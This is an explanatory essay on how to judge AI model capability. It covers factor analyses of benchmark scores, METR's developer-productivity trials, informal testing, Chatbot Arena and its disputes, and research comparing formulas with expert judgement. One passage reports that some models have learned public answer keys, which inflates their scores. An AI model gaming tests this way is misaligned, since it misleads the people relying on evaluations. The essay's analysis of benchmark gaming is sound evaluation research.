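But a bigger model could also learn many separate things from the same text. Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for over a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Charles Spearman thought in 1904 that general intelligence caused this. Krakauer recalls Godfrey Thomson's reply that tests would also correlate if they drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities. A large first component is compatible with both theories.

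For the contingent explanation, Epoch AI points to AlphaGo, which was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. It also cites "Claudiness", the pattern in which Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be odd if improving one ability improved them all, though this training may help with other tasks too. Epoch AI does not consider any of this strong evidence.

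Some of Hardy and colleagues' results also fit the contingent explanation. After they removed the general factor, a model's results on an instruction-following benchmark depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned it, not on its size. Several of the tuning choices associated with better instruction following were also associated with worse results on MuSR, a benchmark of less formal reasoning.

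Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. After adjusting every benchmark for date, that factor still accounted for 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%. So even among models of the same age, some are better than others at nearly everything. A single ability would explain this, but so would differences in budget, since a rich developer can afford to work on every ability.

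Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to check whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual rise with general capability. If they do, models are probably applying a general ability to a task nobody trained them for. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models fail, so the famous examples are not a fair sample. And a failure can come from the harness, as GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 partly did.

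A training experiment would be a more direct test. Researchers could give copies of one model extra training in maths, coding or translation, then test every copy on all three. This would favour a single ability if each kind of training helped about equally with all three subjects, and many abilities if each helped mostly with its own. For now, the evidence seems to favour a mixture, with a strong general component and some skills that developers have to train separately.

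### Attempts to recover separate abilities

Even if a general component dominates, the rest of the variation may contain recognisable abilities. Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in earlier studies mostly reflected model size, and tried to separate the two. He used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning puzzles. Adjusting the scores for each model's number of parameters reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

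Kearns's "structured capabilities model" has two layers:

f = w · log n + u

logit(score) = L · f + e

Here n is the number of parameters, and f is a list of abilities. Each ability grows with size at its own rate, w, and u is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. L gives the weight of each ability in each task, and e is measurement error. The logit converts a percentage into a quantity with no upper or lower limit, to account for scores flattening out near 0% and 100%.

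An ordinary factor analysis of the same data produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. Kearns's model produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects. The second involved steps of logic or a feel for language, as in recognising sarcasm. The third involved keeping track of many changes, such as who holds which object after a series of swaps, and was mostly present in the largest models.

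The dominant factor seems to have broken up mostly because Kearns used the logit, which allows for the flattening of scores. He credits the separation of size from ability, but a version with the logit and without the size term gave almost the same three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. All three factors also still rise with size.

To test whether these abilities were useful, Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted the better models' scores on it from their other scores and the results of weaker models. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for one that used only model size. Kearns's method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks. However, the improvement over principal components could easily be chance (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task, on reasoning about sequences of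 events. The result is promising, but it doesn't yet establish that the three factors are real abilities.

Zhu used a similar test to check whether benchmarks of paid work, such as GDPval, measure anything beyond general test-taking. These benchmarks did not form a separate factor. But describing each model with three numbers instead of one slightly improved predictions of its score on a left-out work benchmark. The improvement was 3.7% of the total variation (95% interval 1.9% to 5.5%), though with some other prediction methods three numbers did worse than one. The three numbers also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks. A single number therefore seems to lose some information, but that information isn't specific to paid work.

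Researchers can also look at individual questions. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses 858 questions from six benchmarks and finds factors that it names quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and misconception resistance. The questions most strongly associated with these factors come largely from GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA respectively, so each factor could reflect a benchmark's format as well as its subject.

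Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, covers more ground, with over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and the answers of 100 models. It estimates how much each question depends on each of several abilities. With two abilities, methods of this kind usually take the form

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are their weights for this question, and b is the question's difficulty. Suppose a question has a weight of 0.2 for safety and 1.5 for reasoning. A model that is one unit better at reasoning then has 4.5 times the odds of answering correctly, while one that is one unit safer has only 1.2 times the odds. Whatever its label, the question mostly measures reasoning.

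Ai2 analyzed ten benchmarks from a safety collection and six reasoning benchmarks without giving the program their labels. The program found two main dimensions that matched this division, and the same two appeared whenever Ai2 repeated the analysis. Most benchmarks matched their labels, but several safety benchmarks measured reasoning as well as safety, or instead of it.

Scores on the bias benchmark BBQ again correlated much more closely with reasoning than with safety. Models that reasoned better tended to score worse on WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. WMDP counts a failure to supply this knowledge as the right result, so a less capable model can look safer.

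WildJailbreak contains harmful prompts, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. The harmful prompts mostly measured safety, while the harmless ones came closer to measuring reasoning. Ai2 adds that such a mixture doesn't necessarily make a benchmark flawed, but it makes the score harder to interpret.

BenchMIRT is good evidence that refusing harmful requests is distinct from the ability to solve problems. It offers less support for the finer distinctions on leaderboards. Its six reasoning benchmarks include MATH (competition math problems) and GPQA (hard science questions), and its main results group both under general reasoning.

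### Pooling flawed benchmarks

Combining many benchmarks helps most when each has its own faults. One may have some wrong answers in its key, another may be too strict about format, and a third may suit one company's models by accident. If these faults favour different models, they partly cancel in an average. But averaging does nothing about an error that affects a model in the same way on every benchmark. For an average of k benchmarks,

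variance of the error = c² + s² / k

Here s is the typical size of the errors specific to one benchmark, and c is the size of the error all the benchmarks share. If s is 8 points and c is 3, the typical error is 8.5 points with one benchmark, 5.0 with four, 3.6 with 16 and 3.1 with 100. Adding more benchmarks can never bring it below 3.

Some errors affect many benchmarks in the same way. A developer that trains its models for benchmarks in general will raise its scores on many of them, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index can overestimate such models. The index also rises if developers report only their best results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards to limit this effect. Ho and colleagues add that benchmarks often lack realism and that the collection they used leans towards maths and reasoning. If nearly every test gives the model a clear and complete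 question, combining the results can't show how well the model handles a confused client.

The number of benchmarks in a pool can also be misleading. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their index without adding information. Two nearly identical coding benchmarks have a similar effect, and any faults they share count twice.

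Hardy and colleagues looked for shared errors in the answers to individual questions. Under each of the six ways they tried of arranging the abilities behind the scores, answers to some questions were more closely correlated than the abilities could explain. They then ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for how each model was tuned and who submitted it. Only one model from the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed there, but about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. The leaderboard was open to anyone and contained many slightly altered copies of the same models, so the top of a list of commercial models may be more stable. Still, a pooled score seems much more useful for separating strong models from weak ones than for identifying the best.

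Two measures can also appear to confirm each other because they share an error. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as before. METR found a similar acceleration in its time horizon, which measures how long a person would need to do the tasks that models can complete. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* warns that both results may come from the same measurement error. If developers began in 2024 to train more heavily on the kinds of tasks found in tests, both measures would rise faster even if models improved no faster at anything else.

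A company choosing a model can reasonably use a pooled index to rule out weak candidates, then compare the remaining few on its own work. The company would learn much less from adding a 42nd benchmark of the same kind, because a fault that all the benchmarks share shows up only when someone compares the scores with results from outside the pool, such as whether maintainers merge a model's code.

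## How accurate is personal experience of AI models?

Many people trust their own experience of a model more than any benchmark. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical users. Of these, 82% had tested models informally with their own prompts, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Such informal experience has no fixed tasks or recorded scores, and users know which model gave each answer.

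People judge some things about AI models more accurately than others from personal experience. The best evidence is on how well they estimate how much faster AI makes their own work.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. After they made their predictions for a task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it.

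The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they were allowed AI, they could use any tool they liked or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported the time each task took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. The effect of AI is then

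S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, in advance | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. Their estimate had hardly changed after months of using the tools.

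The measured slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. A plain comparison of average times gives 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and Becker and colleagues adjusted for this. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the data and got 19% or 24%, depending on which average is being estimated. Lijo also calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, a wide range because nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

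The screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, so an assistant could add less. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools they tested are also very old now.

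The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. The times they predicted correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged AI's effect on their own speed. To judge that effect, a person has to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken otherwise, which they never see. No one in the trial was asked to compare two models, so its results give no reason to think that people can't tell a better model from a worse one.

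People may make this mistake because work feels easier with AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, asked 401 Americans to predict how long simple tasks would take, such as naming ten Olympic medallists, and had 836 others do the tasks. Predictions for unaided work were accurate to within a few seconds on average. With GPT-4o, the tasks took almost a minute longer than predicted. AI saved no time overall, but those who used it rated the work 0.61 points less effortful on a seven-point scale.

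The people who made these predictions had not just done the tasks, but *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) suggests that practice would not have corrected their predictions. Its participants predicted they would need 43 seconds with AI but needed 86, and those who had already done a task with AI were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

### Estimates for newer tools

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and a larger group, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

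METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which made recruiting harder.

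Choices like these probably hid part of the benefit. Suppose a developer has equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the trial shows a saving of about 17%. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thinks it likely that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

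Asking people is much easier. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, because people may use AI to speed through tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate display of their data. The median answers to three versions of this question were between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

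METR gives several reasons to doubt gains of this size. The developers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Two of the survey questions should have given nearly equivalent answers but did not. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

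The gains may still be real. The respondents estimated that their work was worth 1.3 times as much with AI in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, and the value may have risen even if both figures are too high. METR's newest study design, used in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares AI models with each other so that nobody has to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same program with a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight. This was a small pilot, and it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

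### Why a few tries can mislead

When people compare two models informally, chance can affect which one seems better. For example, if one model succeeds on 70% of a person's tasks and another on 60%, and the person tries each model on separate tasks, the weaker model may happen to do better.

| Tasks per model | Better model ahead | Tie | Worse model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.5% | 16.6% | 23.9% |
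| 100 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With ten tasks each, the weaker model scores higher almost a quarter of the time. With 500 each, about the size of SWE-bench Verified, that almost never happens. Giving both models the same tasks helps somewhat. In the best case, where the stronger model solves every task the weaker one does, the stronger model scores higher on ten shared tasks 65% of the time and ties otherwise.

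A person who uses models every day may see hundreds of results, but these rarely come from a fair comparison. People often turn to a second model when the first has failed. Suppose two equally good models each solve a certain kind of problem 60% of the time, at random. The second will solve 60% of the problems the first one failed and seem clearly better, although the first would have solved just as many of them if the user had asked it again.

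Memory can distort the count as well. Someone who remembers every failure but only one success in three will recall a 70% success rate as about 44%. Someone who remembers mainly the successes will overestimate the rate. Writing down each result as it happens prevents both errors and takes little effort.

Knowing a model's name may also affect what people think of its answers. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes two experiments in which telling people that a system used AI to adapt to them raised their expectations. In the second, it also raised their ratings of performance. Their error rates did not change. However, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that a similar label raised people's expectations but not their ratings after use.

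Neither study compared named chatbots. The effect of names is much clearer when language models are the judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that putting a false name on a text shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. People may be less easily swayed, but hiding the names is a sensible precaution.

### What experience can notice

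Informal experience has a large advantage over most benchmarks because the tasks are the user's own. It also includes the follow-up questions, the tone of the answers and the work of correcting them. When Itzhak and colleagues asked people how they judged a model's answers, 92% mentioned correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted their way of working, but most coding benchmarks measure only correctness.

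Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether such preferences could change the result of a comparison. They rewrote benchmark problems to suit different kinds of programmer and had language models judge the answers from each programmer's point of view. When the judge took a beginner's view, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons on the original problems and 94% on the personalised ones. The figure was 8% when the problems were reworded without being personalised. This shows that the better model can differ from person to person, even on problems that started out the same. Because the judges were language models, it doesn't show how often real beginners would change their minds.

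Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about using AI, relies partly on tests of this kind. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, he describes asking every new image model for an otter on a plane. He also gave four language models a writing exercise about a person who can speak only 47 more words in their life. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the words, and GPT-5 counted correctly but wrote in complicated metaphors. These differences are easy to see, but one paragraph from each model is little evidence of how well it usually writes.

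Mollick's test of business judgement was more systematic. He asked each model ten times to rate a dubious idea, a company that would deliver guacamole by drone, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but the models differed widely. Grok rated the idea very highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower ratings. A company that takes advice from one of these models would want to know this, and an ordinary knowledge test would not reveal it. Mollick thinks informal tests can be enough for an individual, but he advises organisations to test models repeatedly on their real work and have experts assess the results.

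Experience can also reveal failures that standard benchmarks don't test for. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on generating text for patients, writes in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that language models repeatedly produced texts that were emotionally upsetting or otherwise inappropriate. He welcomed GPT-4.5 as an improvement in this respect, and others told him it did significantly better in some applications for patients. Standard benchmarks didn't measure emotional sensitivity, and Reiter had tried and failed to get support for building one that did. He says people treat an ability as unimportant because no benchmark covers it, and then see no need to build one.

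Reiter's observation is good evidence that models sometimes write letters that upset patients, since a few examples are enough to show this. It is much weaker evidence of how often each model does so, or of how much GPT-4.5 had improved. To measure either, someone would have to collect many texts from each model and have patients judge them without knowing which model wrote them.

### Chatbot Arena

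Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that turns personal experience into something closer to a measurement. Anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one, calls it a tie or says both are bad, and only then learns which models they were. When the site had collected 240,000 votes, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the public's choices agreed well with those of expert raters.

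Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the strength of each opponent into account. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B, leaving ties aside, is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means that A wins 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means only 53%.

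This solves several problems of informal testing. The voters don't know the models' names, the site records every verdict, and there are far more than ten voters. But they still choose their own prompts, and they may prefer an answer for reasons other than its accuracy. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that, in everyday conversation, people tended to prefer replies from GPT-3.5 to those from its more capable successor GPT-4o. A check of 60 examples suggested that GPT-4o was wordier and less engaging.

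Style matters most when voters can't easily check the facts. Suppose only model A is right in 20% of comparisons, only model B is right in 10%, and the two are equally accurate in the other 70%. When only one model is right, voters notice 60% of the time. Otherwise they go by style, and 70% of them prefer B's. A then gets 0.20 × 0.72 + 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.30, or about 37% of the votes, although it is ten percentage points more accurate.

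*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users with typical questions. That seems too strong, given users' agreement with expert raters, but the concern is fair for long or consequential work, which a quick vote can't assess. Specialised arenas now exist for programming and scientific questions. *DSArena* (2026) has people compare whole data analyses and records the reasons for their votes, which makes it easier to tell whether they chose a report for its analysis or its appearance.

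### The Leaderboard Illusion

Developers care a lot about their place on Arena's leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million comparisons and argued that the rules favoured a few large companies, which could test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release in 2025.

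To show how much luck can affect such a choice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would typically score about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also objected that companies with many models on Arena collect more of its data. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received under a third. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

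Arena disputed much of the analysis. It pointed out that the identical copies' scores agreed within their margins of error, that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could use it. The related benchmark uses a language model as judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of 50 to 100 points from private testing, but Arena replied that their choice of the spread of scores was arbitrary. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expected even this to fade as new votes came in.

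Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, since a lucky score will not repeat. But a developer who has chosen the version voters like best keeps that advantage. Arena considers this good because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is good depends on what voters reward. If they reward charm, private testing will select for charm, and the new votes will confirm the choice.

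Meta's Llama 4 Maverick may be a case where users were right to doubt a leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that the model's rise to second place in April 2025 puzzled users, who didn't find it better than models ranked below it. The ranked version seems to have been slightly different from the one they were using, and "optimized for conversationality". The Decoder reports a similar complaint from a critic who found Claude 3.5 one of the strongest models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower on the same leaderboard.

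Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that its developer tested anonymously now has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. A developer that previews a model on the site must confirm in writing that it will release that same model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired from comparisons. Developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them, although Singh and colleagues had wanted a fixed limit on such tests and the publication of every score.

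### Rising standards

Arena's records also help to explain why people often complain that a chatbot has "got dumber". Sometimes the company has changed the model, but *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people also become harder to please. The study used 1.26 million blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

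For the same pair of models, the share of voters who said that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across the fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it increased for every pair. People who voted for at least a month became harsher over time. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023, probably because they had already used better AI elsewhere.

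Harder prompts could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues couldn't read the prompts, but the rise hardly changed when they adjusted for the prompts' language, length, subject and difficulty. It was 1.30 points a month even for easy, single-question prompts in English. The researchers can't fully rule out changes in how companies ran the models, though the rise also appeared for models whose answers had stayed the same length.

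Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. People kept preferring the same models but became less satisfied with all of them. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has got worse could therefore rerun some of last year's prompts, mix the new answers with the old ones, and pick the ones they prefer without knowing which are new.

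## When is an imperfect benchmark better evidence than personal experience?

A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high is still a better guide to people's weight than a guess from across the room. One can defend a flawed benchmark in the same way:

1. A measure can be informative without being accurate, as long as it tends to go up when the thing it measures goes up.
2. Anyone choosing a model has to rely on some evidence, so what matters is whether the benchmark errs less than the alternative.
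3. The usual alternative is informal experience, which also errs, and its errors are harder to see.
4. Pointing out a benchmark's flaws therefore doesn't, by itself, give anyone a reason to trust impressions instead.

Errors in a benchmark are easier to find than errors in a person's impression of a model, because the benchmark's tasks and scores are written down. OpenAI could ask engineers to review SWE-bench Verified and count its faulty tests, but there is no similar way to check a programmer's memory of a month with Claude. A benchmark may have a long list of known faults only because many people have looked for them.

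This argument shows only that a benchmark has to be compared with experience, not that any particular benchmark is better. Psychologists have been comparing simple formulas with expert judgement in a similar way since the 1920s.

### Simple formulas against expert judgement

In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of making predictions about people. An expert can judge a case from its facts, or someone can put the facts into a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

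By then there were 136 such studies, on subjects such as medical diagnosis, parole violations, success in training and bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl counted a difference only if it was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in eight, and the other 64 showed no real difference. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Years of experience made little difference to their accuracy. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found formulas about 10% more accurate on average.

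The formulas can be very crude. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) put the variables on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. He also tried random weights, choosing only whether each variable should count for or against. The table gives correlations between the predictions and the true outcomes.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
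|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (judged by Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades (judged by Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

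The 0.19 in the fourth row comes from only 23 students, so it is very uncertain, but the other rows show the same pattern. In another study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions based on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors rated features of 193 patients' biopsies and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the features did predict survival.

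Dawes also notes that people who dislike a weak formula often assume that something else must predict better, without producing it. He calls this an "argument from a vacuum". In his example, an admissions formula correlated 0.4 with later faculty ratings, while the committee's judgement correlated only 0.2. A dean objected that "twice nothing is nothing", and Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%.

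### Job interviews

Research on hiring is a closer parallel to informal experience of AI, because some of it compares two ways of conducting a conversation. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting. In a structured one, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that structured interviews correlate 0.42 with later job performance, and unstructured ones 0.19. A well-known 1998 summary had put the correlations at 0.51 and 0.38. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overcorrected for the fact that employers can observe the job performance only of people they hire. Although both new estimates are lower, they show a larger advantage for structured interviews. That advantage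 is an average, and in about a tenth of settings structured interviews probably correlate less than 0.18 with performance, which is no better than a typical unstructured interview.

Sackett and colleagues also found that measures designed for a specific job tend to predict performance better than general ones. Tests of job knowledge correlate 0.40 with performance, compared with 0.31 for tests of general mental ability, or 0.23 in newer data.

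### Does the result carry over to AI?

Researchers had checked the psychologists' formulas against the outcome they wanted to predict. Dawes's admissions formula, for example, predicted how Oregon's professors would rate Oregon's students. By contrast, nobody chose SWE-bench's tasks to predict how well a particular firm would do with a model. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that benchmarks conflate the needs of model developers with those of people who build products on the models, which makes it hard to tell which agent suits a given product.

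The formulas and the experts also mostly worked from the same facts. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) treats this as a ground rule for a fair comparison. Benchmark results and a user's experience are based on different facts, since the benchmark contains other people's tasks and the user has seen the model work on their own. Dawes and colleagues know of few comparisons in which the two sides had different information. They mention some medical studies in which doctors who had examined the patients did better than a formula, and an AI user is in a similar position to those doctors. But extra information often doesn't help. In Pennsylvania, officials who had interviewed prisoners rated their prospects on parole, and the ratings hardly correlated with whether the parolees got into trouble within a year (0.06 at most). A formula using three facts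 from the files did better, though its correlation was still weak (0.22).

Benchmarks are also easier to game than most of the facts in those formulas. A developer can train a model for a test more easily than a student can raise several years of grades to suit an admissions formula. Ethan Mollick notes in *Giving your AI a Job Interview* that some models have learned public answer keys, whether by accident or to raise their scores. Companies can also choose flattering comparisons. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) describes how OpenAI announced a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on the knowledge test MMLU. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step, while the rival models in the comparison had not. It scored 87.2% when tested the same way as its rivals.

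Some AI users quickly learn whether a model's output was right, an advantage that the experts in these studies lacked. Dawes and colleagues point out that clinical psychologists rarely check their predictions against their clients' lives years later. A programmer often finds out within minutes whether a model's code runs. Someone who asks a model to summarise contracts may never learn what it left out, so their impressions deserve less trust.

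Clinicians often objected that a formula from elsewhere might not work in their own clinic. Grove and Meehl replied that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies, it can lose 10% in a new clinic and still be more accurate than they are. This argument requires a measured advantage, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI benchmarks have one over users' impressions. Researchers could do so by asking many users to rank several models by impression, ranking the same models by benchmark score, and checking which ranking better predicts results on the users' later work. Grove and Meehl's other suggestion, that clinics have someone tally a formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases, is easier to apply to AI benchmarks.

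### How often each source picks the better model

An example with invented numbers can make the comparison clearer. Suppose a company wants the model that would do the largest share of its work well, and call that share the model's quality. If a measure correlates r with quality, and both follow a normal distribution, the measure puts two randomly chosen models in the right order with probability

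P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians.

| Correlation with quality (r) | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

Let the benchmark have an r of 0.6 and an employee's impressions an r of 0.3. The benchmark is then wrong about three pairs in ten, which sounds bad, but the employee is wrong about four in ten. (For comparison, the correlations for structured and unstructured interviews would give 64% and 56%.)

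The company can also use both. If their errors are independent, the best combination has a correlation R given by

R²/(1 − R²) = r₁²/(1 − r₁²) + r₂²/(1 − r₂²)

Here R is 0.63 and the chance of getting the order right is about 72%, but only if the company gives the benchmark nearly three times as much weight as the impressions. With equal weights, the chance is about 70%, so adding the impressions doesn't help.

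People may find it hard to give a rule enough weight. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed which baseball players had won an award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Both experts and non-experts got fewer right than they would have by always picking that player, and the experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less.

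The employee's judgment is the better evidence if the benchmark is less relevant to the company's work. Suppose the company mostly writes software for old hospital equipment, and the benchmark's correlation with quality on that work is only 0.1. Ranking by the benchmark now orders 53% of pairs correctly, while the employee still orders 60% correctly. Combining the two gives just over 60%, so the company could ignore the benchmark with almost no loss of accuracy.

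Similar quality among the candidate models isn't by itself a reason to trust impressions over a benchmark. If the models' quality varies half as much and the errors stay the same size, the accuracy of the benchmark in the original example falls from 70% to 61%, while the employee's falls from 60% to 55%. Gaming can make the benchmark less accurate than the employee, but only if it is severe. To lower the benchmark's correlation with quality from 0.6 to 0.3, gaming unrelated to quality would have to spread the scores almost three times as widely as differences in quality do.

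The size of a difference matters too. If a benchmark has an r of 0.6 and two models' scores differ by two standard deviations, the higher-scoring model has about an 86% chance of being better. If the scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the chance is 52%. A personal impression with an r of 0.3 is right about 67% of the time when it favors one model by two standard deviations. A strong impression can therefore be better evidence than a tiny lead on a generally better measure. This fits Chan's advice to take large gaps between models seriously and ignore differences of less than one percentage point.

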